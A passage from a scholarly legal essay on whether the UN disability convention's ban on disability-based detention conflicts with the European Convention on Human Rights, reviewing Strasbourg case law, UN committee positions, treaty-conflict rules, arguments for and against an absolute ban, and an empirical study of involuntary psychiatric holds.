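M.K. was already an involuntary patient, so his case could not show whether Article 2 ever obliges a state to detain someone who is free to leave. The facts of *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019) were closer to that question. A.J., who had a long history of mental illness and alcohol dependence, entered a psychiatric hospital in Coimbra as a voluntary patient in April 2000, the day after taking an overdose. Staff kept him in his building in pyjamas for the first week, then let him move around the unfenced grounds and spend weekends at home. On 25 April he drank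 so much that his mother took him to an emergency department. Two days later he walked out of the hospital and jumped in front of a train.

In 2017 a Chamber of seven judges unanimously found that Portugal had failed to protect A.J.'s life. The Chamber considered that staff should have expected him to leave and attempt suicide again, that an open-door policy did not excuse them, and that they owed a voluntary patient the same protection as an involuntary one. It thought the hospital might have been expected to do more to ensure that he did not leave the grounds. It is hard to see how staff could keep a determined patient there without detaining him. The Portuguese government objected that Article 2 now required it to fence patients in or restrict them, while Article 14 of the CRPD required the opposite.

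In January 2019 the Grand Chamber reversed the finding by fifteen votes to two. It agreed that hospitals must protect voluntary patients from a real and immediate risk of suicide, but said that the authorities must protect patients "without infringing personal autonomy". The Court may apply a stricter standard when the patient is involuntary. A.J. had been calm and had eaten normally on his last day, and nothing had shown that the risk was immediate. The Court found a separate breach because the mother's claim had spent more than eleven years in the Portuguese courts.

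The Grand Chamber therefore did not have to resolve the government's dilemma, and parts of its reasoning leave it open. It thought Portugal's legal framework adequate partly because the law allowed involuntary hospitalisation when a patient needed it. It also described the test as whether staff had used "the restrictive measures available". In a state that had repealed compulsory admission, staff would have a good defence because that measure would not be available. A bereaved family could still argue that the framework was defective because nobody had the power to stop the patient. The Court did not decide that argument in *Hiller* or *Fernandes de Oliveira*.

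Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, joined by Judge Harutyunyan, dissented. He wrote that "the right to life prevails over the right to liberty", especially when illness limits a person's capacity for self-determination. But he also called the government's dilemma false, because there were options between a fence and no monitoring. A doctor could have examined A.J. after the drinking episode. The hospital could have drawn up an individual care plan, put cameras in the common areas or offered patients an electronic tag. His list is a good answer to the Portuguese government, but it is less help when staff can see a patient walking towards the railway line and the patient will not turn back.

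The UK Supreme Court had already gone further in *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012). It found that a hospital had breached Article 2 by giving a voluntary patient at high risk of suicide two days' home leave, during which she killed herself. The court said that staff should have used their compulsory powers if she had insisted on leaving. *Jaklová and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2025) also concerned a voluntary patient, who left a hospital unexpectedly and died, but the breach of Article 2 was in how the national courts had handled his relatives' claim for damages.

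A true conflict between the treaties can therefore arise only when there is a known and immediate threat to life that no voluntary measure is likely to avert. Article 2 would not have required Hungary to detain Plesó, whose doctors predicted only a gradual decline, and it does not require a state to confine someone merely because treatment would help. The duty to protect life also covers threats from other people, so the police may have to protect neighbours whom a deluded man threatens to kill. They can often arrest him under ordinary criminal law, on a ground that does not mention impairment. The starving woman is a harder case because she threatens nobody and is committing no offence.

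### How the Court has treated the CRPD

The Court was receptive to the CRPD at first. It listed the treaty as relevant international law in *Plesó*, and in *Hiller* it relied partly on UN material when it endorsed giving patients as much freedom as possible. In *N. v. Romania* (2017), about a man who no longer met the criteria for detention but had nowhere suitable to go, it considered how to interpret Article 5 of the ECHR in light of Article 14 of the CRPD. Fiala-Butora argues that the Court was initially receptive even to the Committee's call for states to repeal their laws on compulsory admission. But none of these three judgments adopted the absolute ban.

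The Grand Chamber openly rejected the ban in paragraph 205 of *Rooman*, the case of the Belgian patient who had no therapy in his own language. It said that Article 5 as "currently interpreted" does not forbid states to detain people because of an impairment, and contrasted this with the Committee's Guidelines. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty* calls these the most explicit terms the Court had used so far. The word "currently" leaves room for the Court to change its position, but it gave no sign that it planned to. On the same day, in *Fernandes de Oliveira*, it reproduced long passages of the Guidelines without discussing whether they were right.

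Two years later, the Court explained its general approach to other treaties in *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), a case about voting. Spanish courts had taken the vote away from a young woman with a mental disability because she did not understand what a vote meant and was easily influenced. Her mother relied on the CRPD, and the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights intervened in support, but the Court found no violation. It accepted in paragraph 54 that other treaties can offer wider protection than the ECHR, and that it should interpret the ECHR in harmony with them as far as possible. But it added that other bodies' interpretations of similar treaties do not bind it.

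Vrancken (2021) objects in *Disenfranchisement of woman with a disability (yet again) reveals ECtHR's struggle* that the Court explicitly rejected the CRPD's principles and fell back on ones it had devised eleven years earlier. "Rejected" is slightly too strong, because the Court declined to say whether the CRPD imposed stricter duties on Spain. The Court looked for a consensus among European states and found that most seemed to allow voting restrictions based on mental capacity, although Spain had restored the vote to all disabled people in 2018. Every member state has a law on compulsory admission, so the same method gives the Committee's reading on detention very little chance in Strasbourg.

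In more recent judgments, the Court has tightened its control over psychiatric institutions without questioning detention in principle. Triaille (2025) reads *Clipea and Grosu v. the Republic of Moldova*, a November 2024 judgment on protecting patients from ill-treatment, as part of a trend towards stricter scrutiny. In *H.H. v. Finland* (2025), the Court found a breach of Article 5(4) after the Finnish courts refused to hear a woman in person about her compulsory treatment in 2020, partly because they had heard her in an earlier case in 2018.

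Barnes (2026) points out that the Court did not cite the CRPD in *H.H. v. Finland*, even though the Committee had criticised Finland's detention laws only three months earlier. The omission proves little by itself, since the case was about a hearing and the applicant won, but it is consistent with the Court regarding the larger question as closed. In May, the Court again applied the Winterwerp criteria in the usual way in *K.A. v. Austria* (2026).

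### The disagreement inside the UN

The UN's experts disagree. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a general human-rights treaty from 1966, wrote in paragraph 19 of its General Comment No. 35 (2014) that having a disability "shall not in itself justify" detention. Detention must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect the person from serious harm or prevent injury to others. It must be used only as a last resort and for the shortest appropriate time, and a court must review it at the start and periodically afterwards. States must also offer treatment that serves the purpose of the detention, respect the person's views and provide community services as an alternative.

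These conditions resemble the Winterwerp criteria as the Court now applies them. The phrase "in itself" means much the same as "solely" and "of itself", which the drafters of the CRPD left out. According to Fiala-Butora, the UN Human Rights Committee rejected proposals to bring its comment into line with the CRPD, and the CRPD Committee adopted its Guidelines on Article 14 in response.

Pinto de Albuquerque surveyed the views of other UN bodies in his opinion in *Fernandes de Oliveira*. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture accepts that a risk of harm to oneself or others can justify detention. The High Commissioner for Human Rights agrees with the Committee, as did Devandas-Aguilar when she was special rapporteur on disability. Dainius Pūras, then the special rapporteur on health, was more cautious. He wanted coercion to be radically reduced and eventually eliminated, but called this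 "a challenging process that will take time".

The Council of Europe is divided too. Its Committee of Ministers has kept to a 2004 recommendation that allows involuntary placement. But its Parliamentary Assembly has sided with the CRPD and opposed a draft protocol to the Oviedo Convention, the organisation's treaty on biomedicine, that would cover involuntary measures.

General Comment No. 35 is weak evidence of what Article 14 of the CRPD means, because it interprets the 1966 covenant, which has no clause saying that disability shall "in no case" justify detention. It is much better evidence that international law in general contains no absolute ban. A government that accepts the ban therefore has to base it on the CRPD itself.

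### What the Guidelines and national declarations are worth

The CRPD does not give the Committee final authority to interpret it. Article 39 allows the Committee only to make suggestions and general recommendations, and the Guidelines on Article 14 lack even the status of a general comment. Fiala-Butora calls their legal standing unclear and notes that lawyers also dispute the standing of general comments, but he regards the Guidelines as the most detailed statement of the Committee's current thinking.

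The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, said in 2010 that it gave "great weight" to the interpretation of the 1966 covenant by the UN Human Rights Committee, a similar expert body, though the court did not have to follow it. In 2021 the court disagreed with the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination about the meaning of a term in that committee's treaty. On this approach, a government may depart from the Guidelines but should give a reasoned alternative. It cannot just reply that they are not binding, because Article 14 is binding and the government still has to explain what it thinks "in no case" means.

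When they ratified the CRPD, Norway (2013), the Netherlands (2016) and Ireland (2018) declared that they understood it to allow compulsory care or treatment as a last resort and with legal safeguards. Australia, which is outside the ECHR system, had made a similar declaration when it ratified in 2008. The Committee had criticised countries' detention laws since its first reviews in April 2011, so the three European governments had good reason to know that it disagreed with their interpretation. In 2019 the Committee asked Norway to withdraw its declaration.

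Such a declaration is good evidence of what the state thought it was accepting, as long as the state maintains it, but it does not change the meaning of the treaty for anyone else. If its real purpose is to exclude an obligation, it counts as a reservation whatever the government calls it, and Article 46 of the CRPD forbids reservations incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Most European states made no declaration about Article 14, but their silence is weak evidence that they accepted the Committee's ban. Austria ratified in 2008 and Portugal in 2009, before the Committee had reviewed any country, so their governments may have seen nothing to declare against.

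### Applying the rules on competing treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains general rules for interpreting treaties and for deciding which one applies when two conflict. It was adopted after the ECHR, but the Court uses it to interpret the ECHR.

The first step is to interpret the treaties, because interpretation may remove the conflict. Under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. All the ECHR states have joined the CRPD, so the Court should take Article 14 into account when it applies Article 5, but it does not have to adopt the Committee's view. It could use the CRPD to make the conditions for detention stricter, for example by insisting on more serious efforts to find alternatives. Removing "persons of unsound mind" from the list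 in Article 5 would be a much bigger step.

The Court has come close to such a step once. The text of Article 2 of the ECHR allows the death penalty, but in *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010) the Court treated consistent state practice as a strong sign that this exception no longer applied. By then almost every European state had abolished the death penalty in all circumstances. No European state has abolished compulsory admission, so the precedent counts against the Committee's position.

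If interpretation leaves the two treaties incompatible, Article 30(3) of the Vienna Convention gives priority to the later one. The rule applies when all the parties to the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, and the earlier treaty then applies only as far as it is compatible with the later. In January 2019, as the European Court of Human Rights noted in *Fernandes de Oliveira*, Liechtenstein was the only Council of Europe state outside the CRPD. It has since joined, so the condition is now met. (Article 30(4) would in any case apply the same rule between states that had accepted both treaties.)

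If the Committee reads Article 14 correctly, a state bound by both treaties may not detain people on grounds of disability. Some lawyers would say that the treaties are compatible because the state can obey both by not detaining, so Article 30(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is not needed. Others would say that the later prohibition overrides the earlier permission.

Article 53 of the ECHR bars any reading of the ECHR that limits human rights a state has guaranteed in its own law or under another agreement. A government therefore cannot answer a complaint under the CRPD by showing that the detention met the Winterwerp criteria. Article 4(4) of the CRPD likewise preserves any rules elsewhere that are more favourable to disabled people.

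These rules are much less helpful where Article 2 of the ECHR might require detention. Applied mechanically, Article 30(3) would put the later treaty's rule on liberty above the earlier treaty's right to life, and few judges would accept that. Article 10 of the CRPD also protects life, so the same tension exists within the later treaty and a rule about dates cannot resolve it. The clauses that preserve more favourable rights cannot resolve it either, because both rights belong to the same person. A legislature's safest option would be a power to rescue anyone in immediate danger of death, whatever the cause. Whether the Committee would accept that power depends on the unsettled question of disability-neutral laws.

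A patient who thinks that the CRPD prevails will find it hard to enforce in Strasbourg. In *Caamaño Valle*, the European Court said it has no authority to ensure respect for treaties other than the ECHR. There may be an indirect route in countries where ratified treaties form part of national law, because Article 5 of the ECHR requires every detention to be lawful under national law. If the courts of such a country held that Article 14 of the CRPD prohibited a compulsory admission, the European Court would have good reason to find a breach of Article 5 as well. But national judges would first have to accept the Committee's reading of Article 14, which does not bind them.

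A government's obligations therefore depend on what Article 14 means. If the Committee is right, the government must repeal every detention power that depends on impairment, and it cannot use the ECHR to justify delay, except perhaps where someone's life is in immediate danger. If Article 14 forbids detention only when disability is the sole ground, the government may keep a mental health law that satisfies the Winterwerp criteria.

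A state whose hospital lets a suicidal patient leave may face a binding judgment and have to pay damages. If the hospital detains the same patient with a proper medical report and a prompt hearing, the state will probably face nothing worse than criticism from the Committee. A cautious health ministry will therefore tend to keep its detention powers, even if its lawyers think the Committee has the better reading of the treaty.

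## Weighing the arguments for and against an absolute ban

Whether the Committee has the better reading of Article 14 depends partly on whether an absolute ban is defensible in principle. The Committee tends to state its conclusions without giving its reasoning. Martin and Gurbai (2019), in *Surveying the Geneva impasse*, reconstructed three arguments that might support the ban, but two of them are weak grounds for a rule without exceptions.

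There are two arguments for an absolute ban. The first is that detention always harms patients more than it protects them. But that depends on the facts, and eventually there will be a case in which a small loss of liberty prevents a very large harm. The second is that all forced care is torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which international law never permits. On that view, even a brief and gentle intervention that saved a life would count as ill-treatment, which many lawyers dispute.

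The remaining argument, which Martin and Gurbai find the strongest, is that the words "in no case" in Article 14(1)(b) are unqualified and so can express an absolute right. This would be a right not to be detained on the basis of disability, rather than a general right to liberty, which no treaty makes absolute. The ban therefore rests mainly on a claim about equality.

### Equality

1. A state may never detain people on a ground that discriminates against them because of disability.
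2. Mental health laws let a state detain people with a mental disorder who are dangerous or who neglect their health.
3. The same state leaves equally dangerous and equally unwise people free if they have no disorder.
4. The disorder therefore makes the difference, so detention under these laws is discriminatory and nothing can justify it.

Tina Minkowitz, a human rights lawyer and survivor of psychiatric institutionalisation, helped draft the CRPD as a civil society representative. In her 2020 brief to the Court, *Written Submissions on Behalf of Center for the Human Rights of Users*, she argues that every detention under a mental health law is based on disability, because the law applies only to people with a diagnosis. A man with a violent temper and a grudge may worry his neighbours more than most psychiatric patients would, but the police have to wait until he breaks the law. A diabetic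 who stops taking insulin may die, but her doctors can only try to persuade her to take it.

German law shows how much the disorder can matter. In 2009 the Court ruled against Germany for retrospectively extending an offender's preventive detention. Germany then passed a law allowing it to keep some such offenders in custody if they had a mental disorder. These offenders were no more dangerous than before, but their disorder gave the state a ground for detaining them.

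Anna Nilsson, a legal scholar at Lund University, agrees that equality is the right standard but denies that it leads to a ban. In *Objective and Reasonable?* (2014), she argued that the CRPD neither authorises nor prohibits compulsory care, and that such care must be relevant, necessary and proportionate. She developed the argument in a thesis, *Minding Equality* (2017), and then in a book. Her main premise is that a difference in treatment is not discrimination if it has an objective and reasonable justification, the rule applied under the ECHR and by other UN bodies.

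In a review of Anna Nilsson's *Compulsory Mental Health Interventions and the CRPD* (Hart, 2021), the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2022) reports that Nilsson would allow compulsory care to protect a person's own life or health if they need care and cannot make a free and informed decision even with support. The same rule would have to apply to people with and without a psychosocial condition. She is more open to different treatment in suicide prevention, where she thinks a state could justify compulsion for people with certain conditions because no other group is at similar risk of suicide. She insists that this depends on evidence about suicide rates, and that compulsion becomes harder to justify as evidence for voluntary alternatives grows.

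Ruck Keene doubts that the Committee accepts her premise. In a 2018 general comment on equality, it mentioned objective and reasonable criteria only when discussing refusals of reasonable accommodation. It may think that nothing could justify treating people differently in a mental health crisis. He also expects her formulas, taken from the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, not to persuade anyone who regards forced treatment as torture.

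The text of Article 14 counts against part of Nilsson's position. A power to detain suicidal people only if they have certain psychiatric conditions is hard to reconcile with the article's words "in no case", however good the statistics are. Her general rule is much easier to defend, because it would also cover a patient who is delirious from an infection.

Experts who advised the UK government on mental health law in 1999 defended unequal treatment on another ground. They accepted that public safety could outweigh a patient's refusal if the risk was great enough and medical treatment was likely to benefit the patient. This is a real difference between the patient and the angry neighbour, whose grudge doctors cannot treat. But the law does not consistently apply this distinction. In *Hutchison Reid*, the Court allowed a state to confine a man whose disorder did not respond to treatment, and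 he differed from other dangerous people mainly in having a diagnosis.

The equality argument is therefore strong against laws that make a disorder a condition of detention. But it does not show that the state should detain fewer people, because a legislature could also achieve equality by detaining dangerous people who have no disorder. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote in 2009 that states could still detain disabled people preventively if the legal grounds were neutral and applied to everyone. CHRUSP, Minkowitz's organisation, replies that those who propose disability-neutral laws misread this statement, and that their proposals would perpetuate forced hospitalisation. Minkowitz needs a premise about freedom as well as equality to rule out disability-neutral detention laws.

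### Self-determination

Adults may generally refuse medical treatment, even if they will become ill or die without it. If disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, a person with schizophrenia may choose illness over treatment, and the state may not detain them to override that choice. Minkowitz adds that people may also refuse the support the state offers. The Court recognised a "right to be ill" in *Plesó*, but only as one interest for judges to weigh.

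In *Deinstitutionalization as Reparative Justice*, Minkowitz (2024) welcomes the Committee's statement that a personal crisis is not a medical condition, because she thinks describing distress as illness helps make force look legitimate. If she is right, a patient who refuses medication may be rejecting both the drug and the doctor's account of what is happening to them.

The comparison with other patients is the weak point. Scholten and Gather (2018), two medical ethicists at the Ruhr University Bochum, set out the usual conditions for informed consent in *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights*. The patient must have the relevant information, have the mental capacity to decide, be free from pressure and agree. They apply the same conditions to a refusal. A heart patient may refuse surgery because she understands what she is refusing, but if she were delirious,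 her doctors would not treat her refusal as final. Equal treatment therefore seems to require respect for refusals made with mental capacity, but not for all refusals.

The Committee rejects this test, holding that people have legal capacity "regardless of disability or decision-making skills". Its defenders can point out that doctors rarely question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them, so a test meant for everyone may in practice be used mainly on psychiatric patients who refuse. This is a good reason to monitor how doctors use the test but a weaker reason to abandon it, because the delirious heart patient would also lose its protection.

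The self-determination argument seriously weakens the Court's position, even on Scholten and Gather's view of consent. The Winterwerp criteria let a state detain someone who understands the treatment and refuses it, which almost no legal system allows for patients with cancer or heart disease. However, the argument fails where the patient threatens someone else, because the right to refuse medicine does not include a right to injure others.

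### Incapacity

The best-known objection to the ban concerns people who cannot make the kind of choice it protects. In Scholten and Gather's version it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors respect refusals because patients usually know best what will serve their well-being and fit their idea of a good life.
2. During severe psychosis or delirium, some people cannot judge either of these things.
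3. Obeying their refusal can expose them to risks that they would reject if they had mental capacity.
4. A rule that every refusal is final will therefore harm the well-being and autonomy of some of the people it is meant to protect.

Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, attacked General Comment No. 1 more broadly, warning that it threatened disabled people's rights to health, life, liberty and access to justice, and might increase stigma. According to *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, the legal scholar John Dawson argued in 2015 that ambiguities in the CRPD and inconsistencies between its rights make the Committee's reading hard to implement. A less radical interpretation would allow laws to rely on specific impairments in a person's ability to make a decision, but not on broad categories such as "mental disorder".

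Psychiatrists tend to reach a similar conclusion from individual cases. In *Impact of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, Gill and Sartorius used case histories modelled on clinical practice. They reported a consensus that involuntary treatment was sometimes required, though they also called for alternatives to coercion. The consensus is a useful record of clinical opinion, but invented histories cannot show how often compulsion is unavoidable.

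The Committee answers that patients should be given support to make their own decisions. Fairly simple changes, such as providing a calm room or reducing a sedative, can improve a patient's ability to decide. Scholten and Gather cite studies of people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and mild dementia in which such measures made a significant difference. Many people whom a hurried doctor would find incapable could probably make their own decision under better conditions. The dispute is about the people who still could not.

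If nobody can establish what a person wants, the Committee relies on the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences. In practice this is close to the older standard of substituted judgement, under which a relative or guardian chooses what the patient would have chosen. Neither standard is very reliable. Scholten and Gather report that substitutes predict patients' treatment preferences correctly about 68 per cent of the time, and they see no reason to expect supporters to do better.

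Scholten and Gather also think the Committee's model makes a bad supporter harder to challenge. Suppose a mother wants her son to stay at home and tells the doctors that he does not want hospital care. If she is his legal substitute, he or a third party can challenge her decision. If she is his supporter, the law treats her inference about what he wants as his own decision, and he is responsible for the consequences. The Committee wants third parties to be able to challenge supporters, but according to Scholten and Gather it does not explain how. It also opposes the state using mental capacity assessments to decide who needs support, but does not say what should replace them.

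The hardest case is a person whose past and present wishes conflict. Martin and Gurbai describe a woman with bipolar disorder who is entering an acute manic episode. She knows from experience that her manias can endanger her life, but she now insists that she is well and refuses treatment. Suppose that last year, when she was well, she signed a document asking to be taken to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if she objected when it happened.

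On the Committee's reading, her present refusal prevails because she has said what she wants. The Committee encourages advance planning only for times when people cannot communicate their wishes. Scholten and Gather object that this makes her advance directive useless in the situation for which she wrote it. Their objection is powerful because it relies on the plan she made from her own experience, not on a doctor's idea of what is good for her.

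A defender of the ban could say that other people are allowed to change their minds. A man who promises his friends that he will never remarry may still remarry, and no court will hold him to the promise. But we let him change his mind because we assume he understands what he is doing. Without some test of mental capacity, the defender cannot tell a change of mind from a symptom that the woman predicted.

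The defender might instead say that the document expresses her "will" and that her refusal is only a passing "preference". That would respect her plan but let staff hold her against her spoken objection. The ban would then have an exception, and someone, very probably a psychiatrist, would have to decide when a refusal no longer represents the person's real will.

Scholten and Gather's own approach has an awkward result in the opposite case, where the woman's document refused all hospital care but she is now frightened and confused and begs to be admitted. If her earlier wishes override her present ones whenever she lacks mental capacity, staff should turn her away. Scholten and Gather allow for strong reasons to depart from a directive, and most doctors would surely find one. But her present wishes must then count for something even when she lacks capacity, which is part of what the Committee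 has been arguing.

The incapacity objection succeeds against a ban with no exceptions, but it does not justify the Winterwerp criteria, which allow the state to detain people who have mental capacity. Scholten and Gather propose that doctors first help the patient decide, then follow any advance directive, and turn to a substitute decision-maker only if both fail.

### Criminal law

The Committee wants to abolish the insanity defence and the hospital orders that usually follow it. Critics fear that this would put more disabled people in prison. The defence spares people a conviction for serious acts they committed while too ill to understand them. Without the defence and hospital orders, courts will convict some of these people and punish them for acts they were not to blame for. Freeman and colleagues list the loss of diversion from the criminal justice system among the harms of General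 Comment No. 1.

Minkowitz replies that disabled people have the same duties as everyone else and the same right to a fair trial. This position is more attractive than it sounds, because diversion from trial left Marlon Noble in custody for about ten years and Gennadiy Spivak on neuroleptics for almost two. A trial would have given both men a chance of acquittal or, if they were convicted, a sentence of limited length.

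Ordinary criminal law would also protect some very ill defendants. Most serious offences require intention or a similar state of mind. A man who strikes a nurse because he believes he is fighting off a wild animal does not intend to hit a person, so he may be acquitted without a special defence for the mentally ill. But a woman who kills her father because she believes God has commanded it does intend to kill. Under the Committee's approach she would probably be guilty of murder, and her delusion would affect only the sentence. Many people would find this unjust, and Minkowitz's reply does not remove the injustice.

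*Against a singular understanding of legal capacity* opposes treating legal capacity as a single thing that covers both criminal responsibility and the right to make personal decisions. On that view, a state could take the CRPD seriously by widening people's right to decide about their own treatment, and still keep the insanity defence. Article 14 becomes a problem only when the court sends the acquitted person to a secure hospital, because the acquittal itself is not a detention. But few governments would release someone who had just killed a parent because she was too ill to be guilty, so in practice states are likely to keep or abolish the defence and the hospital order together.

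### A reading that condemns almost every law

Another objection is that, under the Committee's reading of Article 14, the laws of nearly all member states put them in breach of the convention from the day they joined. States do not normally join a treaty on those terms, so they probably did not agree to this reading. The psychiatrist George Szmukler, as quoted in *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, calls the Committee's position "dramatically at odds with centuries of legal acceptance" of involuntary detention and treatment, and is not surprised that it has met harsh criticism.

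Others accept the same facts but blame the laws. *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections* proposes that mental health laws in virtually all countries are discriminatory, though it acknowledges not having analysed them systematically. Human rights treaties often condemn things that most governments do, and would have little point otherwise. Centuries of acceptance are also a poor defence of a practice when the people affected had little power to challenge it, as was the case for married women, who spent centuries without full legal capacity.

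Minkowitz says that the drafters meant to change the law. Civil society organisations made up almost a third of the group that drafted the text, and the chair of the negotiations said that they had written 80 per cent of it. She also points out that the World Health Organization (WHO) later withdrew its guide to mental health legislation because it predated the CRPD, and that the African Union adopted a disability protocol in 2018 that prohibits disability-based detention. This is good evidence that others share the Committee's view, although WHO guidance cannot repeal national mental health laws. It is weaker evidence of what governments accepted in 2006.

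Some psychiatrists complain that radical patients' groups took control of the drafting and that governments ratified the result without thinking. If that is true, it supports the Committee's reading of the text. A government's later regret does not change what the text means, though the government can ask the other parties to amend it.

The one truly absurd result comes from a sentence in paragraph 41 of General Comment No. 1, which requires health professionals to obtain a disabled person's consent "prior to any treatment". The next sentence bars anyone else from consenting on that person's behalf. Martin and Gurbai imagine a paramedic who finds a wheelchair user unconscious after a collision with a bus. Read literally, paragraph 41 would forbid the paramedic to give first aid. Martin and Gurbai suspect a drafting error. The sentence requiring consent was not in the draft that the Committee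 published for comment, other passages allow care based on a best interpretation of the person's wishes, and the Committee has never told a state to stop treating unconscious people.

None of the legal arguments for the ban supports that sentence, so the Committee could correct it and keep the ban. The ban on psychiatric detention has harsh consequences for some people, but it follows from a principle that many people hold and is not absurd in this way. The objection based on existing laws is much less persuasive than the objection based on incapacity.

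The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has maintained its position. In its *Concluding observations on the combined 2nd and 3rd periodic reports of Canada* (2025), it called for the repeal of federal, provincial and territorial laws that allow involuntary detention, including laws on treatment for substance use. Fiala-Butora, Stein and Smith (2025) conclude in *Disability human rights standards before the European Court of Human Rights* that the Court has "sharply distanced itself" from the CRPD on involuntary treatment.

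Some writers accept the Committee's goal of a complete ban but favour a gradual transition. *A key, not a straitjacket* (2020) assumes that the Committee interprets the CRPD correctly, but proposes that every country introduce an interim mental health law. Such a law would not fully comply with the CRPD, but it would protect patients during the transition. The European Psychiatric Association holds that ending all coercion without properly funded alternatives would harm patients, according to *Protection of human rights during involuntary treatment in mental healthcare services* (2025). It also wants coercion to remain available as a last resort, so it may still oppose a complete ban even if those alternatives are funded.

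The Committee would answer that a state cannot go on discriminating for a few more years while it builds better services. That is a fair reply to a government that has made no progress since the convention was adopted in 2006, but it is much less convincing to the family of someone who needs a crisis service this week and lives in a town without one.

### What safeguards do

Supporters of the Winterwerp criteria think that medical evidence, judicial review and the search for milder measures restrain doctors. Critics think these safeguards mostly lend authority to decisions doctors have already made. A safeguard restrains a doctor only if someone is able and willing to test what the doctor says, and judges seldom have the expertise to do so. The critics conclude that a hearing often makes a detention look better justified without making it less likely.

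Flynn doubts that the medical evidence is as objective as the Court assumes. She cites a 1994 review by Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, in which agreement between clinicians on major diagnoses ranged in some cases from no better than chance to perfect. She also cites research disputing that clinicians can accurately predict violence or self-harm. The review is old, and clinicians who disagree about the name of a disorder may still agree that a patient is seriously ill. The doubts about prediction matter more, because detention usually depends on a forecast of harm as well as a diagnosis.

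Testing for mental capacity would not fully solve the problem. Scholten and Gather report that trained assessors using a standard tool reach a high level of agreement, so the result depends less on which doctor does the assessment. But that agreement could also come from a shared assumption about what counts as good reasoning.

*Held but not healed* (2026) applies the same criticism to findings about a patient's "best interests". Clinicians and courts present these findings as objective, but the article argues that institutional priorities and a fear of risk shape them, and that the patient no longer counts as an authority on their own needs. Involuntary admission had official support for years. According to *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation* (2026), WHO's earlier guide accepted it as regrettable but compatible with human rights if the law was carefully designed. The guide required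 a mental disorder, a therapeutic purpose, and either a serious likelihood of imminent danger or a need for treatment.

The Court's own cases offer evidence for both sides. Three reviews held in Spivak's absence did not free him, but the first hearing he attended led to his release. Plesó won in Strasbourg only years after he had left hospital, so the judgment could do no more than compensate him.

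H.L.'s case is the best answer to the critics, because the English hospital held him informally, so he had no order to challenge. If a state repealed its mental health act but doctors, relatives and care homes went on controlling people informally, many more patients could end up in his position. The Committee would forbid that too, but enforcing a ban takes people to inspect wards and hear complaints, and mental health laws currently provide some of those people. *A key, not a straitjacket* similarly describes such laws as both permitting discrimination and protecting rights.

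*Reframing involuntary treatment as a sentinel event* (2026) proposes changing the purpose of the safeguards. Services would treat each involuntary treatment as a "sentinel event", the term hospitals use for a serious incident that calls for an investigation, such as an operation on the wrong limb. A court decides whether the patient meets the legal conditions, while investigators could also examine why nobody offered help a month earlier. The Committee would still object to the treatment itself, but the service would have to account for its own failures, which the Winterwerp criteria rarely require.

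### Which disputes evidence could settle

Better evidence could narrow several of these disagreements. Researchers can study how many people regain the ability to decide when they get good support, whether voluntary crisis services prevent as much harm as locked wards, and how often a hearing changes the outcome. They could also track outcomes for defendants in a country that abolishes hospital orders. If support restored mental capacity in almost everyone, the incapacity objection would apply to very few people. If judges nearly always approved what doctors asked for, it would be hard to argue that hearings are a safeguard.

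No study can show whether the manic woman's earlier plan should outweigh her present refusal, or whether it is fair to punish someone for obeying a delusion, because these are questions of value. Whether a state may treat danger that comes from illness differently from other danger is a question of value too, but for governments bound by the CRPD the answer also depends on the legal meaning of "in no case".

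The two sides also differ in how much their positions depend on evidence. Nilsson allows compulsion only while voluntary care cannot achieve the same result, so her position would change with the research. The Committee's equality argument would stand even if compulsory admission saved many lives, because a detention can benefit someone and still discriminate against them. Evidence of benefit would still show how much people would lose under an absolute ban.

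## Weighing the evidence on what compulsory admission does

Defenders of compulsory admission say that it saves lives, while critics say that it harms people and that voluntary help could replace it. Good evidence for either claim is scarce, because researchers cannot ethically choose at random which suicidal people to send home. Comparing detained patients with released ones does not settle the question either, because doctors detain the people who worry them most, so detained patients could die more often even if detention protected them. *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* explains that the differences found in observational studies therefore cannot be attributed to the hospital stay.

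### Borderline cases in Pittsburgh

The best attempt to get round this problem is *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025). It covers 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Emergency doctors assessed them for compulsory admission for the first time between June 2014 and the end of 2023, and detained 78 per cent of them. State law lets one doctor, who need not be a psychiatrist, detain a person for up to five days as a danger to themselves or others because of mental illness.

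Some doctors detained patients far more readily than others, with rates ranging from 64 per cent near the bottom to 93 per cent near the top. A doctor who finished one case took the most urgent case waiting, so patients could not choose their doctor, and which one they saw was largely a matter of chance.

Suppose that Dr A detains 64 of every 100 patients and Dr B, on the same shift, detains 93. Chance, not the patient's condition, decides which doctor a patient sees, so the two groups of patients are alike on average. If Dr B's patients later do worse, the 29 extra detentions are therefore the likely cause. If every 100 of Dr B's patients face 0.75 more violent crime charges than Dr A's, dividing 0.75 by 29 gives an effect of about 2.6 percentage points for each extra detention. Economists call this an instrumental variable design.

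Emanuel and colleagues found that detention raised borderline patients' risk of being charged with a violent crime within three months by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3 per cent. It also raised their risk of dying by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point, from 1.1 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean one additional death for every 100 borderline patients detained, and one additional person charged for every 38 or so. The estimates are imprecise. The standard error for deaths is compatible with an increase of about 0.2 to 1.8 points.

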